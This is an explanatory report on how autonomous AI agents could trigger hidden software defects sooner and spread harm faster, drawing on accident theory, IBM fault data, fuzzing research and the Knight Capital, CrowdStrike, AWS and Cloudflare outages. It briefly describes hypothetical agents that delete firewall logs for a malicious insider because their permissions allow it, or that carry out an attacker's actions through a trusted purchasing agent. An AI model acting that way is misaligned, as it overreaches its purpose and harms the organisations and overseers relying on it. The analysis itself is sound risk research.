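# How autonomous agents shorten the time between a hidden defect and real harm

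## What is a latent defect, and what keeps it harmless?

A latent defect is a flaw in software, its settings or the instructions people give it that has not yet caused harm. Large computer systems always contain some. Most never hurt anyone, because a flaw does nothing until some event, called the trigger, sets it off. The trigger can be a rare combination of inputs, an employee misinterpreting a rule, or an attacker looking for flaws.

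People used to cause many of these events, at human speed. Companies now give a growing share of the work to AI agents. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, carries them out through tools such as a command line or an email account, and acts on the results. Agents work fast, in large numbers and often unsupervised, so they could set off latent defects sooner and do more damage before anyone reacts. The size of this effect depends on what was keeping the defects harmless.

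Latent defects fall into three kinds. A bug is a mistake in the program itself. For example, a payroll program might divide where it should multiply when it calculates pay for staff who earn in two currencies. If the company employs nobody like that, the mistake can stay in the code for years. A misconfiguration is a wrong setting in otherwise sound software, such as a digital key that an administrator issued for reading one folder but that also permits deleting the whole drive. An ambiguous specification is an instruction or rule that can be read in a way its author did not intend. A manager who writes "clean up the old files" may mean duplicate downloads, but the words also cover signed contracts from 2019.

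Computer scientists have long put vague sentences in the same class as coding errors. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues that set out common terms for the field, says that a service can fail because it departs from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The paper calls a fault "dormant" until some input activates it.

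### Dormancy, spread and reaction time

The rest of this report refers to three periods. Dormancy is the time from a defect's creation to its trigger. Spread is the time from the trigger to serious harm. Reaction time lasts from the first harm until people stop it, including the time they take to notice it.

In an invented accounting firm, an administrator creates a key so that a reporting tool can read a folder of monthly summaries. By mistake, the key also allows deleting files across the shared drive. The tool only reads files, so the mistake does no harm. Much later, a manager asks a clerk to clean up the old files. The clerk's account cannot delete client folders, so she borrows the tool's key from a shared note and works through the drive, opening each folder before she deletes it.

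| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | The administrator creates the key |
| 3 September 2026, 9:00 | The clerk starts deleting with it (trigger) |
| 9:10 | She deletes a folder that a colleague still needs (first harm) |
| 9:50 | The colleague, missing a contract, has asked around and found her; she stops |
| 15:00 | She would have deleted the last client folder (serious harm) |

Dormancy was eighteen months, reaction time was forty minutes, and the spread would have been six hours, so the firm lost only a few folders. In general, if *h* is the time from the trigger to the first harm, *r* the reaction time and *s* the spread, people prevent the serious harm when *h* + *r* < *s*. For the clerk, in minutes, that is 10 + 40 < 360. The margin was wide enough to prevent serious harm even if she had worked much faster or her colleague had reacted much more slowly.

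### Several weak layers have to line up

The key led to the deletion only because the firm left it in a shared note, the manager wrote a loose instruction, and nobody had set up a warning for mass deletions. The psychologist James Reason based his account of accidents on this pattern. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) reviewed disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the Chernobyl explosion. He distinguished active failures, which have an immediate bad effect, from latent failures, whose damage may not appear until they combine with a local trigger. In his view, the people at the controls usually contribute only the last cause, long after designers, managers and maintenance staff have contributed the others.

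Reason supported this with an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, which identified 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984. He estimated that operators had initiated about 8% of them and that most of the rest came from maintenance or managers' decisions. The figures come from nuclear plants forty years ago, so the percentage does not carry over to software, though the pattern may.

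Ten years later Reason (2000), in *Human error*, gave the idea its best-known form. He compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese with holes that open, close and move. An accident happens only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. He now spoke of latent *conditions*, which may exist for years before they combine with active failures and local triggers to cause an accident. This concept is broader than a latent defect in software. PSNet's *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)*, an entry on an American patient-safety site, gives the example of a hospital that uses several types of infusion pump. None of the pumps is faulty, but the variety makes a nurse more likely to program one of them wrongly.

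Reason concluded that although nobody can foresee every trigger, people can find latent conditions and remove them before anything happens. The physician Richard Cook was less sure. He wrote in *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems always run with many flaws in them, and that people don't remove them all partly because of cost and partly because it is hard to see beforehand how a given flaw could contribute to an accident. Reason had conceded something close to this in 1990, when he called his own metaphor "far from being a workable theory" and said it would fail if people could identify latent failures only in hindsight. Who is right probably depends on which of the three kinds of defect is involved, since an administrator can list every key and what it permits but would find it much harder to list every way of reading a sentence.

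A flaw may remain even after somebody notices it. A second idea that came from the *Challenger* disaster, the normalization of deviance, is that people come to see a practice that breaks a safety rule as normal because no disaster follows, time after time. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies this idea to AI companies. An administrator who notices the broad key after a year has what looks like a year of evidence that it does no harm.

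### Tight coupling, or having no slack

Reason's model explains why harm needs a coincidence, but it explains less about how quickly things go wrong once the coincidence occurs. The sociologist Charles Perrow explains that better. He began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, four failures interacted there. Three had happened before, and operators would have easily handled any one of the four alone. Together, the failures produced misleading readings, the operators responded as they had been trained, and over half the core melted. All of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

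Perrow explained such accidents by two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned. Tight coupling means that nobody can delay or reorder the steps of a process, there is only one way to reach the goal, and there are few spare supplies or people. Perrow's example of loose coupling is a university, where people can replace an absent teacher or delay or retract a mistaken decision. A dam is simple to understand but tightly coupled, since nobody can isolate a failing part from the rest. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) defines a "normal accident" as one in which everyone tries hard to be safe, but complexity lets two or more failures interact unexpectedly and tight coupling turns that interaction into a cascade.

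Only the coupling half of this theory fits the accounting firm. Perrow reserved the term "normal accident" for surprises that nobody could have designed out, and he excluded Bhopal and Chernobyl because people there had made large, avoidable mistakes. An over-broad key is also an avoidable mistake. Coupling still applies because it determines whether someone has a chance to step in. The software engineer Michael Nygard applied the idea to computing early. In *Normal Accidents* (2007), he called a web system tightly coupled when its processes run very fast and engineers cannot isolate one part from another, and he expected small incidents in such systems to grow into large ones.

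Speed alone is not enough, then. If the firm's drive kept deleted folders in a recycle bin for thirty days, a program could empty the drive in a second and the staff would still have a month to restore the folders. Coupling also depends on who is using the system. When a clerk used the drive, she took half a minute to open each folder and look inside, and that delay gave the system slack that no engineer had designed.

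### Why most defects stay harmless

Accidental slack of that sort protects a great many systems, and it comes from three habits or limits of people.

Few people use the software in a way that triggers the defect. Users do the same few things over and over, and testers have usually removed the bugs that those actions would trigger. Avižienis and colleagues note that dormancy varies with the fault and with how much people use the system, and that most of the faults left in large, complex software need intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests that rarely occur. Even a triggered defect may do no harm, because the program may overwrite the bad value before anything uses it, or unplanned redundancy may compensate for it.

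People also hesitate when something looks wrong. A clerk who opens a folder named "old" and finds this year's contracts will probably stop and ask the manager. Cook describes organisations as ambiguous, often on purpose, about how to trade production against risk, and observes that the staff who do the work resolve this ambiguity through their actions. They are also usually the ones who block a developing accident that has got past the built-in safeguards. Reason borrowed the organisation theorist Karl Weick's description of reliability as "a dynamic non-event". Nobody notices the constant adjustments people make because nothing happens, so a firm that replaces the clerk may not know that she was a safeguard.

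Finally, attackers have limited time. Someone skilled enough to find an odd misconfiguration at a small accounting firm can earn more from other work. This is more an economic argument than a measurement, and the protection is much stronger for obscure targets than for famous ones.

Luck can also keep a defect harmless. According to Perrow, after Bhopal the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same potential for catastrophe. They did less harm because the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest houses was different, so a long record without a disaster is weak evidence that a system is safe.

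### What an agent takes away

The fullest official description of agents comes from six cyber-security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Their guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), describes agents as systems that are meant to run without continuous human intervention and can pursue underspecified objectives. Both features are selling points, but they also directly affect the human buffers against latent defects.

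An agent makes far more attempts in a day than a clerk and is less tied to the usual routes, so it reaches rarely used paths sooner. The agencies imagine an agent that installs security updates and has permission to write anywhere on the company's machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "please clean up the firewall logs". A human technician might have hesitated and asked why, but the agent does both because its permissions allow it, and the record of network traffic is lost. Attackers gain time too. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reports that malicious actors already build AI models into their operations to automate reconnaissance and develop attack tools.

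An agent given the accounting firm's task, with the same key and the same instruction, deletes a needed folder in the first second and the last client folder after two minutes. The colleague notices almost immediately that her contract is missing, but she still needs forty minutes to find the cause. Even if she found it in half that time, all the client folders would already be gone.

Reaction time may even get longer. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker works through a trusted purchasing agent, and the logs look legitimate because every action carries the agent's identity. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that when several agents work in a chain, one agent's faulty output becomes the next one's input, which makes the error hard for people to trace, and that people have more to check as the number of agents grows.

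The agencies' scenarios, like the accounting firm, are invented, and they probably overstate how readily an agent continues without asking. Anthropic's figures on its coding agent, Claude Code, show that on the most complex tasks the agent stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to the summary in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*. About 20% of new users' sessions run with full automatic approval, and the share rises above 40% as users gain experience. Experienced users also interrupt more often, but they still leave more than 90% of steps alone, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from the same research. When software calls Anthropic's models directly, people have some form of oversight over 87% of the agent's actions on simple tasks and 67% on complex ones.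 An agent that asks about unclear instructions is a safeguard against ambiguous specifications. It is less effective against misconfigurations, because a key that grants too much access works without error and gives the agent no reason to ask.

### More harm, earlier harm or earlier discovery

None of this settles whether agents leave the world worse off. Suppose the agent at the accounting firm reaches the broad key years before any clerk would have. If an audit that December would have caught the key, the agent has caused harm that would not otherwise have happened. If some clerk or script was going to wipe the drive in 2029 anyway, the firm suffers the same loss sooner. If the agent deletes only one folder, and the staff restore it from a backup and the administrator replaces the key, the early trigger has spared the firm something worse.

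Agents using software at machine speed could therefore cause more harm, cause the same harm sooner, or mainly reveal defects earlier, and the mix may differ between bugs, misconfigurations and ambiguous specifications. Telling these outcomes apart requires estimating what would have happened without the agent, which accident investigations do badly. Perrow complained that when investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B, and nobody checks the plants that had both and ran without trouble.

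## Why does faster use trigger hidden defects sooner?

Agents reach rare defects sooner mainly because they take more actions in a day. A short calculation shows how much sooner.

Suppose that every action in a system has the same small probability *p* of triggering a certain defect, whatever happened before. On average, it then takes 1/*p* actions to trigger it. Let *r* now stand for the number of actions per day instead of the reaction time. The expected wait is

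1 / (*p* × *r*) days.

The chance of a trigger within a given period takes one more step. A single action leaves the defect dormant with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* actions all leave it dormant with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is very close to exp(−*p* × *n*), where exp is the exponential function. In *t* days there are *r* × *t* actions, so the chance of at least one trigger is

1 − exp(−*p* × *r* × *t*).

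If a defect has a *p* of one in a million, one person who takes 100 actions a day will trigger it after 10,000 days on average, or about 27 years, and has a 3.6% chance of triggering it in any one year. A thousand agents that each take 5,000 actions a day will together trigger it after about five hours on average, and the chance that they go a whole day without triggering it is under 1%.

In the formula, the chance of a trigger depends on the number of actions, so doing the same work faster doesn't raise it. If an agent did the person's 36,500 actions for the year in one afternoon and then stopped, the chance would still be 3.6%, though any harm would come earlier. But companies will presumably have agents do more work, because people tend to use more of something when it becomes cheap.

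Real actions also differ in how risky they are. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each query to an AI model its own probability *p* of producing a bad output. The chance of at least one bad output is then one minus the product of all the (1 − *p*) terms. The paper studies rare behaviour of the model itself, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical, which a test of a thousand queries can easily miss and a deployment with billions of queries can bring out. Much of the risk came from the few queries with the highest probabilities, which rose so regularly with the number of queries that a small test could forecast a larger deployment. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. A company could estimate some of its agents' risks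 this way before deploying them, provided that its test queries resemble the real ones.

### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

The classic evidence on how rarely software faults appear comes from IBM. *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (Edward Adams, 1984) analysed faults that customers had reported in the company's software between 1975 and 1980. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reprinted his data for nine major products, with faults grouped by the average time a user would take to encounter each one. The last column here applies the triggering formula to a user who does a thousand times as much of the same work.

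| Average wait for one user | Share of all faults | Share of the failures a user meets | Wait with 1,000 times the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% | 5 years |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% | 19 months |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% | 6 months |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% | 8 weeks |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% | 18 days |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% | 6 days |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% | 44 hours |
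| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% | 14 hours |

People often cite Adams, correctly, for the claim that about a third of faults each appear once in roughly 5,000 years of use. The share was between 31% and 35% for all nine products. *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) also reports a third, but gives the rate as one failure in 60,000 months of operation. *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems* (Littlewood, 2005), a set of slides, puts more than 60% of the faults at 5,000 years, which fits the table only if one adds the faults with a 1,580-year wait.

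These numbers explain how software can be full of faults and still work. Littlewood estimated that Windows XP contained more than a million faults, yet the time between Windows failures had risen from about 300 hours in the 1990s to about 3,000. By the triggering formula, a single user of Adams's products would have met fewer than 1% of the listed faults in a year. With a thousand times the use, that user would have met about 55% of them. Faults with a 1,580-year wait would have appeared as often as the most frequent faults did before, and there were seventy times as many of these rarer faults.

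Adams concluded that once a product had been in service for some time, a typical IBM customer was better off repairing most faults only when they caused trouble. Most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from a small number of frequent faults, and fixes could introduce new faults. The case for waiting is much weaker for a fault that will appear in five years than for one that will appear in 5,000.

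The data are old and come from mainframes. They also leave out any fault that no customer had encountered by 1980, so the true share of very rare faults was probably higher. Adams measured years of use, so we cannot calculate *p* for a single action from his table.

IBM could learn about a fault that one customer would meet about once in 5,000 years only because it had so many customers. Among 5,000 customers, such a fault appears about once a year. Popular software therefore already got a thousandfold use from its many customers long before agents, and the vendor could send everyone a fix after a few of them had been harmed. By contrast, only the accounting firm uses its over-broad key. A misconfiguration or a loosely worded instruction usually belongs to one organisation, whose own staff used to be almost the only people who could trigger it by accident. Agents therefore probably raise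 the odds of triggering these defects more than they do for bugs in popular programs.

### What the harm costs once it starts

An earlier trigger may cost very little if somebody stops the harm at once. Suppose that a defect makes an agent send customers $5 refunds that the company doesn't owe them. The loss is

harmful actions per second × cost per action × (time to notice + time to stop),

with both times in seconds. Together they make up the reaction time. At ten refunds a second and a reaction time of 20 minutes, or 1,200 seconds, the agent sends 12,000 refunds and the company loses $60,000. A clerk with the same misunderstanding who sent one refund a minute would lose $100 before anyone stopped her. The trading firm Knight Capital lost money through fast automation in much this way in 2012, well before AI agents.

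Speed can therefore raise the total loss in two ways. If a company makes its agents ten times as fast and gives them ten times as much work, it should expect ten times as many triggers, and each will cause ten times the loss before people react. The expected yearly loss rises a hundredfold, but only while many different defects remain and the reaction time stays the same. A cap on how many refunds an agent may send per minute would directly limit the first term of the formula.

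The formula also assumes that harmful actions continue at a steady rate and that each does the same amount of damage. But an agent that deletes folders stops when there are none left. If an agent emails a confidential client list to the wrong person, the first message may do nearly all the damage, so reaction time hardly matters.

The time it takes to notice a mistake is often the hardest part to predict, because some mistakes leave no visible sign. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) has an example from the Alto 2, an early personal computer. Because of a design error, neither error correction nor error detection worked in a quarter of its memory. The builders took two years to notice, since the memory chips were good and most single wrong bits don't make a program fail. The defect did little harm in that time, but ten wrong refunds a second would cost $4.3 million in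 a single unnoticed day.

### Speed without variety finds little

The triggering formula treats every action as an independent trial, but many actions repeat earlier ones. Littlewood points out that software that fails in certain circumstances will always fail in them, so the uncertainty is about when they will occur. An agent that pays the same sort of invoice five million times is, for most bugs, repeating a single test. The value of *p* therefore depends on the mix of work as much as on the defect.

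Engineers have studied this closely in fuzzing, where an automated tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any of them break it. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which the number of bugs found rose roughly in proportion to the amount of code the tool reached. That amount grew only logarithmically with time, so each doubling of the time added about the same amount of new code.

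In *Fuzzing* (2020), Böhme and Falk measured how adding machines affects the search for bugs, using almost 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. Finding the same bugs in half the time took twice as many machines, but finding linearly more different bugs in the same time took exponentially more machines. Böhme and Falk compare this to collecting baseball cards, where each new card is harder to get than the last. The first result may be too pessimistic, since *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that N well-coordinated machines can search more than N times as fast as one. Even so, a thousandfold increase in speed should reveal the same defects in about a thousandth of the time, but far fewer than a thousand times as many defects.

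However, a new kind of use can uncover many defects at once. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) ran two fuzzing tools for three days each on programs from Ubuntu, a popular version of the Linux operating system, and found 4,908 bugs in 675 programs. The study did not run the same campaign on another set of programs that Google's machines had already fuzzed extensively, because a few more days seemed very unlikely to find anything new.

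The same thing happens when people do the testing. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) set out to explain why large software packages become reliable so slowly. They observed that a debugging team improves a program quickly and then makes little further progress, but a new tester who receives the "tested" program often soon finds important bugs. They argue that this happens because testing removes only the bugs that prevent the program from passing the tests people run. It leaves the largest number of latent bugs consistent with passing those tests, and a later change in how people use the program may trigger them.

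An agent that replaces a clerk may use the same system differently. It may use the command line instead of a menu, or open files in an order no person would choose. If so, a record of ten years without trouble under clerks is only weak evidence about what will happen in the first week with agents. That record is much stronger evidence if the agent does exactly what the clerk did.

### Copies of one model make the same mistake together

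A thousand agents are usually copies of one model, or of very few models, so they tend to misread the same instruction in the same way.

There are some measurements of this from forecasting. For *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), researchers had agents answer 50 yes-or-no questions and compared which ones each agent got wrong. For two agents running the same model, the correlation between their errors was 0.68 on average, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. It ranged from 0.59 for Llama models to 0.83 for Mistral models. If *N* agents have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

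*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

independent agents. Ten copies are then worth about 1.4, and a thousand copies only about 1.5. A prediction market of ten copies was right 68% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70%, and the copies were all right or all wrong together far more often than chance would produce.

Correlation between agents' errors leaves the average number of mistakes unchanged. For example, 1,000 agents might each have a one-in-ten chance of misreading "clean up the old files". If they err independently, about 100 misread it every time, and people can compare their work with that of the other 900. If they are perfect copies, there is a 90% chance that none misreads it and a 10% chance that all 1,000 do. The wait for the first mistake is then longer than the triggering formula predicts for independent agents, but the resulting loss is far bigger. If 100 copies each sent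 ten wrong $5 refunds a second, they would lose $6 million in 20 minutes.

Buying models from several companies may help less than hoped. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data as one cause.

That result probably overstates the problem. It correlates the gaps between each forecast and the actual outcome, so three forecasters who answered "fifty-fifty" to everything would have a perfect correlation of 1. Errors also correlate when an outcome surprises everybody. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues more generally that how much excess agreement one finds depends on what one assumes independent models would look like, and on which models and questions one compares. Neither forecasting study looked at agents that act through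 tools. The evidence that identical copies with identical instructions make the same errors seems fairly strong, but whether different companies' models do so is still an open question.

### Attackers do not wait for chance

*p* doesn't apply to attackers, because they choose where to look. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, the security engineer Ross Anderson describes the processors that banks use to protect the PINs of cash-machine customers. These had existed for about 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry had paid attention to them. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Others soon found many more, and the attacks left the technology largely ineffective. Anyone applying the triggering formula to those two decades would have concluded that *p* was tiny, even though hardly anybody had tried to attack the processors.

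Anderson adds that hostile testers are much more effective than friendly ones, and that evaluators paid by the vendor often find far fewer flaws than competitors or students seeking glory. Once an attacker knows how to trigger a defect, the probability per attempt may be close to one. Agents can shorten the search for that trigger, so they can also make attacks happen sooner, though for a different reason from the one in the formula.

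### When testers get there first

Everything so far assumes that the fast agents are already working on real files and real money, but they could also be used for testing. Software reliability growth models apply the same mathematics to testing and give a more hopeful result, because failures become rarer as testers find and remove faults.

In these models, a fault with failure rate λ has probability exp(−λ × *t*) of not being triggered during a testing time *t*, and testers remove it if it is triggered. After testing, the fault adds on average λ × exp(−λ × *t*) to the program's failure rate. This amount is close to zero for frequent faults, which testers have nearly always removed by then, and for extremely rare ones, which hardly ever cause a failure. It is largest at λ = 1/*t*, where it equals 1/(*e* × *t*), or about 0.37/*t*. A program with *N* faults therefore has an expected failure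 rate of at most *N*/(*e* × *t*), a bound that Bishop and Bloomfield published in 1996 and that *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) explains.

With 100 faults and 10,000 hours of testing, the bound is one failure every 272 hours. A thousand times as much testing lowers it to one every 31 years.

Brady and colleagues showed that the failure rate of large systems tends to fall in proportion to 1/*t*, which is close to the worst case and agrees with Adams's data. At that rate, a program needs at least 10,000 hours of testing before it can run for 10,000 hours between failures. Littlewood asks for tens or hundreds of times as much testing. Even if testers see no failure in 10,000 hours, he gives the program only about an even chance of surviving the next 10,000. At human speed, establishing high reliability therefore takes a very long time. A thousand agents working in parallel could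 do 10,000 hours of testing in ten hours, if they didn't all try the same things.

Whether failures become more frequent depends largely on how much use increases relative to testing. If a company tests a program a thousand times as much and its customers then use it a thousand times as much, failures occur about as often as before. Suppose only the use speeds up. Ten human testers who each take 100 actions a day for 100 days make 100,000 attempts, which leaves a 90% chance of missing a defect that one action in a million triggers. The customers' thousand agents then trigger it within hours. If those agents had first spent a day testing a copy of the system, the chance of missing the defect would have been under 1%.

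Testing prevents harm from a hidden defect only if the tests resemble the later use, somebody recognises the failure when it happens, and somebody repairs the defect. Anderson proved that, under ideal conditions, making bugs easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally, but one of those conditions is that defenders fix each bug as soon as they find it. According to Adams, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time somebody reported them. Customers may also have good reason to delay an update that could stop a critical system from working.

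Repairs can also introduce new defects. Cobb and Mills report that Adams traced most of the failures he examined to an earlier attempt to fix something else. Linger writes in *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* that products commonly reached a point where programmers introduced new errors as fast as they removed old ones. Finding defects faster does little for such a product unless its makers also get better at repairing it.

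Even excellent testing by a vendor covers only part of the problem. It can remove bugs from a file-sharing program before anyone buys it, but the accounting firm later creates the broad key and tells the agent to clean up the old files. The firm would have to test that setup itself, by letting the agent try the job on a copy of the drive with the same key and instruction. If the agent then deleted every client folder in two minutes, the firm would lose only the copy.

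## What did fast automation do with hidden defects before AI agents?

Ordinary automation, which follows fixed instructions, triggered hidden defects at machine speed long before AI agents existed. In one of the best-documented cases, an American trading firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

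Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It contained a function called Power Peg, which used a counter to stop sending orders once a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, Power Peg would have kept sending orders if anything had activated it, but nothing did for seven years.

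In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors that would begin on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, technicians copied the new code onto the router's servers over several days, but one technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

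The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began emailing staff about a "Power Peg disabled" error. It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, Power Peg began filling customers' orders and kept trading after they were filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. Over about 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others.

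Knight lost about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. In the loss formula's terms, it made about 1,500 wrong trades a second for 2,700 seconds, at an average cost of $115 each. These are only averages, because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight closed its positions.

As the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by almost $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit might have stopped the router within about a second.

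Staff therefore spent most of the reaction time finding the cause. Knight had no clear rule about when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, so the router kept trading while they investigated. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused orders carrying the flag to activate Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC said a simple double-check of the servers could have prevented this. It also criticised Knight's response to an earlier mistake. In October 2011, one of the firm's trading desks kept using data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday, which cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

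Knight agreed to pay $12 million. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to have limits that prevent such orders. The SEC had adopted the rule in November 2010, six months after the flash crash, a sudden market plunge, so Knight should already have had an automatic limit.

### Three later failures

CrowdStrike sells software that watches computers for signs of attack, and it regularly sends new detection rules to customers' machines. In a version released on 28 February 2024, one type of rule had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the mismatch went unnoticed because the tests and the first rules of this type all had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the program never needed the missing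 value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent a rule that did need it. The program tried to read a value that wasn't there, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike sent the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, or about 109,000 for every minute it was available. Withdrawing the update did not fix machines that had already crashed, and it took ten days for about 99% of the usual number of machines to be online again. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports network disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals at the time of the update, though a few may have had other causes.

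The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, began with a defect in its DynamoDB database service. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address directory. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how one program regularly writes a plan listing the correct addresses and three copies of another program apply it. On 19 October 2025, one copy fell far behind and replaced a new plan with a very old one. Another copy, which was deleting old plans at the same moment, deleted the one now in use, and this removed every address for DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region.

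Engineers call such a bug a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. The automation could not repair the damage. People identified the cause after 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but other services had failed in the meantime, and the whole event lasted more than 14 hours.

Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained the delay in a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. His colleagues took 15 minutes to find the one alarm, among hundreds, that pointed directly to the cause. Many of their repair tools also relied on the program that had broken. Howard said that a test might run a million times without producing the sequence of events that caused the failure. A mathematical check of the original design would also have missed the bug, because the design was correct and later code changes had introduced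 the bug. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that, to make the system more reliable, AWS had added the spare copies, the clean-up and several other parts involved in the failure.

The following month, on 18 November, a routine security improvement caused an outage at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. Cloudflare uses a machine learning model to detect bots, and every five minutes it generates a file listing the traits the model uses. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the database query behind this file relied on an old assumption about which tables it could access. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions, and the query began to return duplicates. The file, which normally listed about 60 traits, grew past a limit of 200, and the software that read it crashed.

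Customers saw the first errors at 11:28. The database produced good files at some times and bad ones at others because engineers were updating it gradually, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, hosted on other companies' machines, happened to fail as well, so the team suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. In *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare admits that its own security controls had kept staff from the tools they needed. The crash began in the bot detector because the software could not handle an oversized file, not because of the AI model's judgements about traffic.

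| Case | Latent defect | Dormancy | Trigger | Spread | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Old function that no longer stopped | 7 years | Orders carrying a reused flag | Minutes | 45 minutes |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 21 fields but 20 values | 142 days | A rule that used the 21st field | Under 78 minutes | 78 minutes |
| AWS, October 2025 | Race condition | No date published | One program's unusual delay | Immediate | 2 hours 37 minutes |
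| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Query with a false assumption | No date published | A change of permissions | 23 minutes | 3 hours 2 minutes |

The times to stop are only roughly comparable, because CrowdStrike's figure runs until the update was withdrawn, while AWS's runs until DynamoDB's addresses were restored. Cloudflare later put the period of significant failures at about two hours and ten minutes.

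### Quick to notice, slow to understand

Three of the companies noticed the trouble quickly. Knight's staff saw the position growing when the market opened, AWS called in its engineers immediately, and one of Cloudflare's automated tests detected errors within three minutes. CrowdStrike's reports don't give the time it noticed. People then spent most of an hour or longer working out what was wrong, or how to undo it. More alarms would probably have helped little, and Howard warned that adding one after every incident can make the important alarm harder to notice.

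Speed clearly shortened the time harm took to spread in all four cases, but the evidence that it shortened dormancy is weaker. Knight's router had been trading quickly for years without activating Power Peg, and CrowdStrike's first four rules of the new type worked on customers' machines. At Knight, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, dormancy ended because people made a change that caused the software to do something it had never done before. Only the AWS outage fits the triggering formula well, because the same programs repeated the same work until a rare delay occurred. These four famous failures also can't show how often fast automation triggers defects, because companies don't publish reports about updates that go well.

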